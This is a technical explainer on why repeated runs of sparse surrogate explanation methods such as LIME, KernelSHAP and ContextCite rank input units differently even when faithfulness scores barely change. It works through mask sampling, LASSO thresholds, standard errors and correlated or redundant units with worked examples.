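# Run-to-run stability of sparse explanations: why rankings change more than faithfulness scores

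## Sparse surrogate explanations and what counts as a repeated run

A sparse surrogate explanation is a short weighted list of the parts of an input that most affected a machine-learning model's output. The methods that produce these lists do not need access to the model's internals. They hide random subsets of the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The few parts with a non-zero weight in the formula make up the explanation. Engineers use these lists to check whether an image classifier relies on the background of a photograph, or to find which sentences of a retrieved document influenced a chatbot's answer.

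Because the hidden subsets are random, a second run on the same model and input can rank the parts differently. Yet the usual scores of how well an explanation matches the model may barely change. The details of the procedure explain how both can happen.

### The procedure on six sentences

Suppose a language model reads six sentences about an imaginary bridge and answers the question "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" with "1931".

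1. The Harlow Bridge crosses the river at its narrowest point.
2. Work on the foundations began in 1928.
3. The bridge opened to traffic in 1931.
4. Its towers stand forty metres high.
5. A plaque on the north tower gives 1931 as the opening year.
6. A ferry still runs in summer.

The method first splits the input into interpretable units, parts that it keeps or hides as a whole. Here the units are the sentences, so d, the number of units, is 6. For images, the units are usually superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike.

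Next, the method draws masks. A mask is a vector of d zeros and ones, in which a zero hides a unit and a one keeps it, so (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) hides sentences 3 and 5. Six sentences allow only 2⁶ = 64 masks, which is few enough to try them all, but 98 sentences allow about 3 × 10²⁹, so the method has to use a random sample. The sample size n, called the mask budget, is the number of masked inputs that go to the model in one run.

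The method runs the model on each masked input and records one number, such as the probability of the answer "1931". Suppose this probability is 0.97 when the model sees both sentences that give the opening year, 0.95 with sentence 3 alone, 0.90 with sentence 5 alone and 0.02 with neither, and that the other four sentences make no difference. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which makes them a poor fit for a linear formula, so some methods convert them to logits, log(p/(1 − p)). The four values become 3.48, 2.94, 2.20 and −3.89.

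Now the method fits the surrogate, a linear formula with one weight per unit:

$$g(v) = b + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_6v_6$$

Least squares picks the weights that minimize the total squared gap between the formula and the model. Fitted to all 64 masks, it gives sentence 3 a weight of 4.06, sentence 5 a weight of 3.31 and the rest zero. Runs with 20 random masks would usually miss these values, each by a different amount. Some methods also make certain masks count for more in the fit.

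The last step keeps only a few of the unit weights. The standard tool is LASSO, a form of regression that adds a charge for the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

Here yᵢ is the output recorded for mask i, vᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i keeps unit j, πᵢ is the weight of mask i (1 for every mask if the method does not weight them), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to absolute values, a unit that improves the fit too little gets a weight of exactly zero. In the example with all 64 masks, λ = 0.01 shrinks each of the two non-zero weights by 0.04, and would drop any unit whose least-squares weight was smaller than 0.04 in absolute value. The units with non-zero weights form the support, which here is sentences 3 and 5.

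### LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains individual predictions of any classifier. One of the paper's tests used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The number of graduate students who trusted it fell from 10 of 27 to 3 after they saw the explanations.

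LIME's units are words or superpixels. For each mask, it randomly picks how many units to keep and then which ones. It weights each mask by its closeness to the full input, using the kernel exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a user-set width. Finding the best K units is intractable, so LIME uses LASSO to choose K of them and then refits their coefficients by least squares, which removes LASSO's shrinkage. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 15,000 masks per explanation in their simulated experiments, with K = 10.

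They also called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel weights the samples. This weighting makes masks far from the input less of a concern, but it does not establish that two runs will agree. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) soon reported sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME that users should not overlook.

The method is still in use. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran a sentence-level LIME on language-model prompts as a baseline for their own technique. Their prompts had roughly 15 to 24 sentences, and they allowed 2ᵈ masks or 1,000, whichever was smaller. They measured D as cosine distance and set σ to 0.25. In the bridge example, this kernel gives a weight of 0.89 to a mask that keeps five sentences, 0.25 to one that keeps three and 0.004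 to one that keeps a single sentence. The fit therefore depends mostly on the masks nearest the full prompt, so the number of masks allowed overstates how much evidence a run has used. Rezaee and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on the same masks, so λ can also differ from run to run.

KernelSHAP weights masks quite differently. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. They proved that only these values satisfy three conditions on additive explanations. One of the conditions, local accuracy, requires the weights and the constant to add up exactly to the model's output on the full input. They then showed that a weighted linear regression recovers the Shapley values if a mask that keeps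 k of d units has the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With six sentences, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/6 to masks that keep one or five sentences, 1/24 to those that keep two or four, and 1/36 to those that keep three. Single-sentence masks are therefore among its most heavily weighted, while the LIME kernel nearly discards them. The full and empty inputs have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both. In the bridge example, the surrogate's unit weights are the same as in the unweighted fit, 4.06 and 3.31, because only two sentences matter, but the constant moves from −2.50 to −3.89.

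KernelSHAP in this form has no penalty, so its surrogate explanation is not sparse. In their experiments, Lundberg and Lee added a LASSO penalty, corrected for its shrinkage, and found that this gave accurate values from fewer model evaluations. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. This is an early record of run-to-run variation, but it covers only the weight of one feature and not how the features rank.

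The third method, ContextCite, was built for language models. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, wanted to know which parts of a supplied text had led a model to write a given statement. It follows the bridge example almost exactly:

- The units are sentences, and hiding a sentence means deleting its tokens from the context.
- Every one of the 2ᵈ masks has the same chance of selection, and all masks count equally in the fit.
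- The target is the logit of the probability that the model would produce the original response, given the masked context. The response itself stays fixed, and the model writes nothing new.
- LASSO, with λ at 0.01, fits the surrogate, and its weights serve directly as the scores. There is no refit.

The budgets are far smaller than LIME's. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks on datasets whose contexts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences and in one case reached 872. Their worked example uses 32 masks to explain a response about Antarctic weather from 98 sentences, so it estimates three times as many weights as it has observations. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution in that case, but LASSO can still work if few sentences matter. To check this, they deleted sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if its deletion changed the probability of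 the statement at least twofold. They found few relevant sentences even in long contexts. With small budgets, LASSO also predicted the effect of unseen masks more accurately than least squares did.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a surrogate of this kind holds only for the example at hand, so every new example needs its own masks and its own fit. Users therefore tend to keep n low, and they often act on the order of the results. ContextCite's applications pass the top few sentences back to the model to check or improve an answer, or flag them for a person looking for planted instructions.

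### Faithfulness scores and rank stability

A faithfulness score measures how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. One family of scores tests the surrogate's predictions on fresh masks that were not used in the fit. The user can compute R² on these masks, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. The least-squares surrogate for the bridge reaches 0.78 over all 64 masks. It falls short of 1 because sentences 3 and 5 can stand in for each other, and a sum of separate weights cannot represent that. ContextCite's evaluation uses a related score, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random masks. Because LDS ranks masks rather than units, a high value does not mean that the units would keep their order in another run.

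Deletion tests hide the top-ranked units and measure how far the output falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the drop in the log-probability of the response after removing the top k sentences, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same measure alongside LDS. In the bridge example, removing sentence 3 gives a drop of 0.07, and removing both sentences 3 and 5 gives a drop of 3.88. Insertion tests start from an empty input and restore the top-ranked units first. Image studies often hide a growing fraction of the pixels and take the area under the resulting curve, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does. Under deletion, a smaller area means a more faithful ranking.

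All of these scores depend on how inputs are hidden, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without its protocol. The inspection study fills hidden pixels with zeros and limits its claims to that protocol. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) replaces deleted features with their training averages, repeats the test with random draws from the training data, and compares the result with deletion in random order.

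Rank stability is how well the order of the units agrees between runs. Researchers usually measure it with a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, or with the overlap between the top k units of each run. Neither measure involves comparing the explanation with the model, so an explanation can be perfectly stable and still be wrong.

### Five reasons why two explanations differ

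The word "stability" covers more than repeated runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, defines the "stability issue" as variation due to changes in the input, the perturbation process, the sampling, repeated runs or the underlying model. The survey adds that someone reading the explanation cannot tell which of these caused the variation. The causes need different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

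From here on, a run means one complete execution of the method with newly drawn random masks and the same model, input, units and settings. Rank stability means agreement between the rankings from such runs.

**A model that answers non-deterministically** can also make explanations vary between runs. This hardly affects ContextCite, which scores a fixed response, but it can matter when a user has only a text interface. The black-box version of LIME in Rezaee and colleagues' work generates a new completion for every mask and compares it with the original sentence. Unless the model always returns the same text for the same prompt, even identical masks can produce different weights. Theoretical work tends to exclude this variation; *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes deterministic measurements.

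If the segmentation changes between runs, the units change too, and there is no common list to rank. Even when the segmentation is fixed, the choice of method affects how well runs agree. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applied LIME to images of documents and found that segmentation was the dominant influence on consistency. With Quickshift, a common superpixel algorithm, the average Spearman correlation was only 0.432. Finer grids made explanations less stable, as one would expect when the same number of masks is used to estimate more weights.

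A repeated run can use a slightly altered input. The user rewords a sentence or adds a little noise to an image, then checks whether the explanation changes. The inspection study uses "stability" in this sense, but it uses "run-to-run variance" for variance across models trained from different random seeds.

**A repeated run can include retraining the model.** The freight study trains and explains each model twenty times and correlates the feature rankings across all 190 pairs of replications. The rankings may legitimately disagree, since two trained models can rely on different features. But changing the test data at the same time can inflate the disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counted pairs of features whose order was unstable across 50 retrained models. It found that 37% of the pairs were unstable when the test data changed along with the seed and 23% when the test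 data was fixed, so more than a third of the instability in the first case came from changing the test data.

Variation from new masks is the easiest of the five to isolate, because a user can rerun the method and change nothing else. It is also the easiest to hide, because fixing the random seed removes it. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, used ContextCite with 64 masks per call to trace statements through long agent conversations, and fixed the seeds so that a retry after a memory failure would reproduce identical scores. That is sensible engineering, but a test that reran their code would find perfect agreement. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found perfect stability for SHAP on two of its datasets because the output was almost deterministic. When masks are sampled at random, a fixed seed makes the ranking repeatable but no better founded,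 because another seed would have been just as legitimate and might have put sentence 5 first.

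## How random masks lead to different weights and different selected units

A new seed changes which masks a method draws, and so which comparisons go into its fit. Suppose that in a run of 20 masks on the bridge text, five masks keep both sentences that give the opening year, three keep only sentence 3, seven keep only sentence 5 and five keep neither. Least squares on those two sentences gives weights of 3.45 for sentence 3 and 3.91 for sentence 5. The fit to all 64 masks gave 4.06 and 3.31, so this run ranks the two sentences in the opposite order.

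The draw of masks is quite ordinary, but it affects the weight of sentence 3 because that sentence's effect depends on sentence 5. Hiding sentence 3 lowers the logit by 1.28 if sentence 5 remains and by 6.84 if sentence 5 is hidden too, and the weight is a compromise between these two numbers. This run kept sentence 5 in 12 of its 20 masks, so the smaller number had more influence on the weight.

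### The standard error of a weight

A short calculation gives the size of these errors when each mask keeps each unit with probability one half, independently of the others, as in ContextCite and the image version of LIME. The calculation also assumes that all masks count equally and that n is well above d.

Let wⱼ be the weight that least squares would give unit j if it used all 2ᵈ masks. This weight equals the model's average output with unit j kept minus its average output with unit j hidden. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives an equivalent expression for the values that image LIME approaches when its kernel is very wide. Game theorists call these weights Banzhaf values, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that a regression over all subsets returns them exactly.

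The best linear surrogate differs from the model's output on mask i by a residual rᵢ, and σ is the standard deviation of this residual over all masks. We can then derive the error in one run's estimate in four steps.

1. Subtract ½ from every entry of the masks. Each entry cᵢⱼ is now +½ or −½, and the squares in a column add up to n/4.
2. With many masks, the columns are nearly uncorrelated. The estimate therefore misses its target by about (4/n) Σ cᵢⱼrᵢ.
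3. Each product cᵢⱼrᵢ averages zero over all masks, since otherwise a different weight would fit better. Its variance is σ²/4, because cᵢⱼ² is always ¼.
4. The sum of n such products has variance nσ²/4. Multiplying by (4/n)² gives 4σ²/n.

The standard error of a weight is therefore about

$$s=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With σ = 0.1 and n = 100, s is 0.02. The weight would then be within 0.04 of its target in about 95% of runs. Two runs typically differ by about √2 × 0.02 = 0.028, which is more than s because each run has its own error. Halving s takes four times as many masks.

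*Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) states the general result for regressions whose linear formula is wrong. The variance of the estimates is 1/n times

$$E[xx^\top]^{-1}\,E[r^2xx^\top]\,E[xx^\top]^{-1}$$

where x is a row of the data, here a mask with a 1 added for the constant. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that it reduces to the usual textbook formula if the truth is linear and the errors have the same spread everywhere. Half-and-half masks give the simple result for a single weight without either condition, because cᵢⱼ² is the same for every mask. The errors of two different weights can still be correlated, however.

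### Interactions between units act as noise

In most regressions, σ comes from measurement error. Here there may be no such error, because a deterministic model returns the same output whenever it receives the same masked input. But σ is still positive if the effect of one unit depends on which others are present. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) showed that random regressors and a nonlinear truth together make estimated slopes vary "even in the complete absence of error". Each mask has a fixed residual, but each run draws different masks and so has different residuals.

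In the bridge example, the residual is −1.39 when a mask keeps both date sentences or neither, and +1.39 when it keeps exactly one. So σ is 1.39, and s is 0.62 with 20 masks and 0.17 with 256. The two target weights are only 0.75 apart, so a run of 20 masks can reverse their order.

The scale of the output also affects how well the surrogate separates the two sentences. If it predicts the probability of "1931" instead of its logit, the target weights become 0.50 and 0.45, and s with 20 masks is 0.10. The gap between the weights is then half a standard error, compared with 1.2 standard errors on the logit scale.

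Garreau and Mardaoui also tested an even simpler deterministic model, which returns 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape spans p superpixels, each of them gets a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 masks and plotted the spread of the weights around these values. If all masks count equally, the formula for s gives a standard error of about 3% of the weight when the shape spans two superpixels and about 10% when it spans four. Each weight gets smaller relative to its error as more units have to be present together.

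If the model adds up separate effects of its units, σ is zero, and least squares returns the same weights in every run that has enough distinct masks. So if a deterministic model's least-squares weights vary between runs, that is a sign that its units interact.

### Many units, few masks and narrow kernels

The formula underestimates s when d is a large share of n, because chance correlations between the columns make the units harder to separate. Replacing n with n − d − 1 roughly corrects this. With σ = 0.1 and 100 masks, s rises from 0.02 to about 0.03 for 50 units and to about 0.07 for 90.

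When there are fewer masks than units, as in ContextCite's example with 98 sentences and 32 masks, the fit depends on the penalty. Two columns of 32 random entries have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value in roughly one of every few hundred cases, and 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs. Each run is therefore likely to include several pairs of sentences whose effects are hard to separate with its masks, and these pairs will differ from run to run.

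The way a method draws its masks also affects s. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that text LIME is equally likely to remove any number of words. Some masks therefore remove almost everything and others almost nothing, which gives any two columns a correlation of about ⅓. This correlation raises s by about a fifth for the same σ.

When d is small, drawing masks without replacement can avoid some of the error. For six sentences, 64 random masks drawn with replacement cover only about 41 of the 64 possible masks. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes this for KernelSHAP and notes that the variance falls to zero once the method has evaluated every mask. Drawing 48 of the 64 masks without replacement would already halve s. For 98 sentences, the difference is negligible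 because repeats almost never happen.

**A locality kernel reduces the number of masks that count.** If mask i has weight πᵢ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i^2}$$

The effective number of masks, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single mask takes nearly all the weight. As long as the weighted masks keep and hide each unit about equally often, n_eff replaces n in the formula for s. With half-and-half masks on the bridge text, the cosine kernel of width 0.25 that Rezaee and colleagues used gives 100 masks an n_eff of about 57. If σ stays at 0.1, s rises from 0.020 to 0.026. A narrow kernel may also lower σ, since the model may be closer to linear near the full input, so s could rise or fall overall.

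The loss can be far worse in the version of LIME that Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analyse in *GLIME*. Its kernel is exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden superpixels and σ is now the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, a mask that hides one superpixel has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that hides 10 of 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. In a run of 2,000 masks over 20 superpixels, the masks closest to the full image are typically about two that hide three superpixels each. Every further hidden superpixel divides the weight by nine million, so the effective sample size is about two. The penalty then dominates the fit and pushes all the explanation's weights towards zero.

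Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each. They compared the top 20 superpixels of each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. At this width, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. Removing the kernel made LIME more stable, while removing the penalty instead helped only a little.

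A mask's weight depends on the distance measure as much as on the kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui describe LIME's default for images as cosine distance with a width of 0.25. With these settings, a mask that hides half the superpixels has a weight of 0.50. The same width can therefore give substantial weight to nearly all of a run's masks or to almost none, depending on the distance measure.

A user can estimate s from a single run, because the fit's residuals give an estimate of σ. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) does this by dividing the weighted sum of squared residuals by n minus the number of selected features, then using the result in a standard formula for weighted regression. That formula assumes that masks with low kernel weights have larger errors. If the residuals are about the same size for all masks, it gives roughly 4σ²/n however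 uneven the weights are, so it doesn't account for the loss of effective sample size. For a narrow kernel, the sandwich formula or a few repeated runs would be safer.

### What convergence theory guarantees

Several papers prove that LIME's weights converge as n grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a linear model of tabular data and found an error of order 1/√n, the same rate as in s. They also found that a poorly chosen kernel width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Using more masks does not fix this, because the weights converge to the wrong values.

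In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg extended the analysis to any bounded model. Their theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to bring all the weights within a total distance ε of their limits with probability 1 − η. Later papers did the same for text and images. If the model's output is at most 1 in absolute value, the required n grows in proportion to

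- d⁹ e^(10/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε² for text,
- d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε² for images,

where ν is the kernel width. The 1/ε² again means that half the error takes four times as many masks. The other factors are so large that the theorems guarantee nothing at realistic budgets. For 72 superpixels, ν = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the image expression exceeds 10⁴³, while LIME's default is 1,000 masks. Mardaoui and Garreau concede that a long text or a narrow kernel would make the required n "unreasonably large".

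These are worst-case bounds, and typical behaviour is much better. With σ = 0.25 and equal mask weights, the formula for s suggests that about 1,800 masks would reach the same accuracy for 72 superpixels. The theorems prove that a limit exists and identify it, but s is a better guide to how many masks to use.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) is the main study of KernelSHAP's variance. Covert and Lee could show that the original method converges to the Shapley values, but not that it is unbiased at a finite n. So they built a second version that is provably unbiased and whose variance provably falls as 1/n. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data, and nearly all the error in both was variance rather than bias. For the original method, the variance multiplied by n stayed constant as n grew, which suggests that its variance also falls as 1/n.

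The unbiased version was much noisier. It needed about 30 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy on the census data, and over 1,000 times as many on a German credit dataset. The reason, which is closely related to the role of σ, is that the original method fits a regression to the masks it has drawn, so any part of the output that is a plain sum of unit effects adds no error. The unbiased version replaces part of that regression with its theoretical average, so this error no longer cancels and the whole output contributes noise.

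*Shapley Values* (2025) addresses the convergence question that Covert and Lee left open and shows that the original method's errors approach a normal distribution with a sandwich-type covariance. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the terms that such a large-sample formula ignores. For a bounded output with errors of the usual size, a budget that grows in proportion to d log⁴ d is enough. This is a much milder requirement than d⁷, although the constant is unspecified.

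These results all concern surrogates without a selection step, so they don't cover sparse explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg explicitly omit this step and plot every coefficient over 100 runs, rather than the usual top few, because the ranking itself is random.

### When a unit enters the support

With half-and-half masks and uncorrelated columns, the LASSO problem splits into one small problem per unit. If ŵⱼ is the least-squares weight, LASSO picks the w that minimizes

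$$\tfrac18(w-\hat w_j)^2+\lambda|w|$$

The solution moves ŵⱼ towards zero by 4λ, or sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value is less than 4λ. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.04, as in the bridge example.

Since ŵⱼ differs between runs, a unit near the threshold enters the support in some runs and not in others. If the errors are roughly normal, a unit with target weight w enters with probability

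$$P(\text{selected})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|w|-4\lambda}{s}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{-|w|-4\lambda}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The second term covers estimates that pass the threshold with the wrong sign, and it is usually tiny. Take w = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and s = 0.02. The target is half a standard error above the threshold, so the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%. Two runs disagree about this unit 43% of the time. The table gives the probability for other weights, with σ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.04.

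| Target weight | 100 masks (s = 0.02) | 400 masks (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.08 | 98% | over 99.9% |

More masks settle the units on either side of the threshold. A unit exactly at the threshold stays at 50% for any budget.

How strict the penalty is depends on the threshold relative to s, so the same λ can be strict for one model and very lenient for another. In the bridge example with 20 masks, s is 0.62, about 15 times the threshold. Each of the four irrelevant sentences would enter the support in about 95% of runs, with a different small weight each time. The penalty looks effective in the fit to all 64 masks only because that fit has no random error.

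How the weights are computed after selection also affects how different two runs look. Plain LASSO gives a unit that barely passes the threshold a weight close to zero, so little changes if the next run drops it. But LIME refits the selected units by least squares, so a unit that crosses the threshold when its estimate moves from 0.039 to 0.041 goes from a weight of zero to about 0.041, and can rank above several units that were already selected.

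### Other ways to choose the units

Some methods keep the K units with the largest weights instead of applying a threshold. The support then has a fixed size, so a unit can enter only if another leaves. Suppose the last place will go to one of two units, with target weights of 0.05 and 0.04. If s is 0.02, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.028, and the unit with the smaller target weight is selected in about 36% of runs.

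Ribeiro and colleagues' original LIME also stops at K units, but takes them from the LASSO path, the order in which units enter the model as λ falls. Least angle regression (LARS) can trace this path. It starts with the unit most correlated with the output and raises its weight until a second unit is equally correlated with the part of the output not yet explained. Then it adjusts both weights together until a third unit matches their correlation, and so on.

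This gives the same K units as keeping the largest weights when the columns are perfectly uncorrelated. It is noisier with random columns because the residual still contains the effects of units that have not yet entered. In the bridge example, the spread of the leftover output for an irrelevant sentence is 2.96 at the first step and 1.39 once both date sentences are fully in the model.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, isolated this effect with a noiseless model whose output was x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, where the three features were independent. Least squares would recover these weights exactly in every run, but with 1,000 samples, x₃ entered the LASSO path before x₂ in about 20% of runs. When the second feature enters, about three quarters of x₁'s effect is still in the residual, so x₁'s chance correlations with x₂ and x₃ can determine which of them enters first.

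Forward stepwise selection would do better in this example. It gives each new unit its full least-squares weight before selecting the next, so it removes x₁'s effect completely before comparing x₂ with x₃. But its first choice is as noisy as LARS's, and an early mistake changes the residual for every later choice. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the same kind of statistical test for stepwise methods as for LASSO. Keeping the K largest least-squares weights avoids the problem of unentered effects but requires n well above d.

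Choosing λ by cross-validation, as Rezaee and colleagues did, adds another source of variation. Cross-validation splits the masks into groups, fits the surrogate on some groups, tests it on the rest, and picks the λ with the lowest prediction error. A new run has new masks and usually new groups, so the threshold changes too, which affects all the units at once. Suppose s is 0.02 and there are 20 irrelevant units. With a threshold of 0.04, about one of them is selected per run. If another run halves λ, the threshold falls to 0.02 and about six are selected. When several values of λ give almost the same prediction error, small differences between runs can cause such a shift.

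### One hundred explanations of the same prediction

Zhou and colleagues also showed how much these effects can change an explanation in practice. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case. Each run used 1,000 new synthetic samples and selected the top five features with LASSO. The samples were random feature values instead of masks, but they serve the same purpose in the fit. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and the order of those three varied between runs.

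In a smaller experiment on a random test case, the average Jaccard index over 20 runs was 0.61 for the top feature alone, 1.0 for the top two and the top three, and 0.66 for the top four. The same two features therefore always filled the first two places, but their order sometimes changed. A split of 15 runs to 5 between the two orders would give an index of 0.61. The third feature never changed. The fourth was close to arbitrary, since an index of 0.66 implies that only about 15% of pairs of runs agreed on it.

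That case was less stable than most. Its index for the top five features was 0.59, compared with an average of 0.80 over 50 test cases. LIME was much less stable on a neural network that predicted sepsis from hospital records. It had 600 features, one for every combination of a measurement and an hour, and still used 1,000 samples. The average index over 50 patients was 0.54 for the top feature and 0.34 for the top five, so two runs typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

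## How correlated and redundant units become interchangeable

The 600 features in the sepsis records probably overlapped a good deal. A patient's measurement at one hour is usually close to the same measurement an hour later, so an explanation can swap one for the other with little loss. People call such features correlated, a word that covers two different problems for a sparse surrogate. Two columns of the mask matrix are correlated if a run tends to hide the same two units together. Two units are redundant if the model can do without either of them as long as it has the other. Better masks can remove the correlation between columns but not the redundancy between units.

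### Correlated mask columns

If a method keeps or hides each unit independently, the expected correlation between any two columns of the mask matrix is zero. Chance correlations remain, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n masks, which is 0.18 for 32 masks and 0.06 for 256. Some sampling schemes, including text LIME's, also introduce correlation. A method that always hides two neighbouring sentences together gives them identical columns. A surrogate for tabular data that uses realistic records instead of independent masks inherits the data's correlations, such as the one between a tumour's perimeter and its area.

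Correlation makes it hard to divide credit. If the columns of units A and B have correlation ρ and the residuals are about the same size for every mask, least squares gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat w_A+\hat w_B)=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1+\rho)}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat w_A-\hat w_B)=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho)}}$$

At ρ = 0.9, the error in the total is 27% smaller than with uncorrelated columns, but the error in the difference, which the ranking depends on, is more than three times as large.

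LASSO tends to resolve this uncertain split by giving one unit all the weight. When two columns are identical, every way of dividing a positive total between them gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so the solution is not unique and details of the software determine which unit gets the weight. When the columns are only similar, the one that matches the output better in a given run enters first. It accounts for most of what the other could have explained, and often keeps the other out of the support.

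In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) review the statistical literature on this problem. They describe LASSO's choice among correlated variables as random, and add that LASSO may fail to separate relevant from irrelevant variables "regardless of the amount of data available". The irrepresentable condition guarantees the right selection. Roughly, it limits how closely the relevant columns can reproduce an irrelevant one. Checking it involves regressing the irrelevant column on all the relevant ones, reversing the sign of any coefficient whose unit has a negative weight, and adding up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

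Suppose sentences A and B both have positive weights and uncorrelated columns, while sentence C has no effect but its column has a correlation of 0.6 with each of theirs. Regressing C's column on theirs gives coefficients that add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. LASSO's shrinkage leaves just enough of A's and B's effects unexplained for each of their columns to have a correlation of λ with the residual. C's column would then have a correlation of 1.2λ with the residual, which is above λ, so C enters the support. Lowering λ doesn't help because it reduces both values by the same proportion. More masks don't help either if the sampling scheme creates the correlation.

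Commonly used masks do better than this. With a correlation of ⅓ between all columns, as in text LIME before weighting, and q relevant units with positive weights, the total is q/(q + 2). This is always below 1, but it reaches 0.75 with six relevant units, which leaves less room for chance errors. In ContextCite's example with 98 sentences and 32 masks, chance correlations alone can break the condition. If five sentences matter, about two of the other 93 would violate it in a typical run, and these would usually differ between runs. With 256 masks, violations would almost never happen.

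To make selection more repeatable, Nouraie and colleagues first rank the variables with a method that allows for their correlations, then multiply the penalty on the variable ranked r by 1 − 1/r. The top variable gets no penalty and the second gets half the usual penalty. This helps when one of the correlated variables is more useful than the others. But they study ordinary datasets. When an explanation is repeated, the initial ranking would also come from new masks, so its order of two equally useful units would be as arbitrary as LASSO's choice between them. They also note that stability selection, which counts how often a variable is selected over many subsamples, doesn't solve the problem, because the selections are divided among the correlated variables.

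### Redundancy in the model's response

Units can be redundant even when they are masked independently. The simplest case is a model that returns 1 if its input contains A or B and 0 if it contains neither. If masks keep each unit with probability 0.5, the average output is 1 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so A's target weight is 0.5. B's is the same, and the best linear surrogate is 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B.

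| Units kept | Model | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The residual standard deviation σ is 0.25, R² is ⅔, and the standard error of each weight is s = 0.5/√n.

Only the masks that keep exactly one of the two units can affect their order. For all of these masks, the model outputs 1 and the surrogate's prediction is too low. Least squares reduces this error by giving more weight to whichever unit appears more often without the other. The order therefore depends only on which masks the run sampled and contains no information about the model. A ranks above B if the run has more masks with A without B than with B without A, and below B if it has fewer.

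This makes the two orders equally likely at every n, apart from ties, so using more masks shrinks the gap between the estimates without making its sign more predictable. With 20 masks, the two counts are equal in about 13% of runs, which produces an exact tie. With 10,000 masks, both weights will usually be within 0.01 of their targets, but two runs will still give opposite orders half the time.

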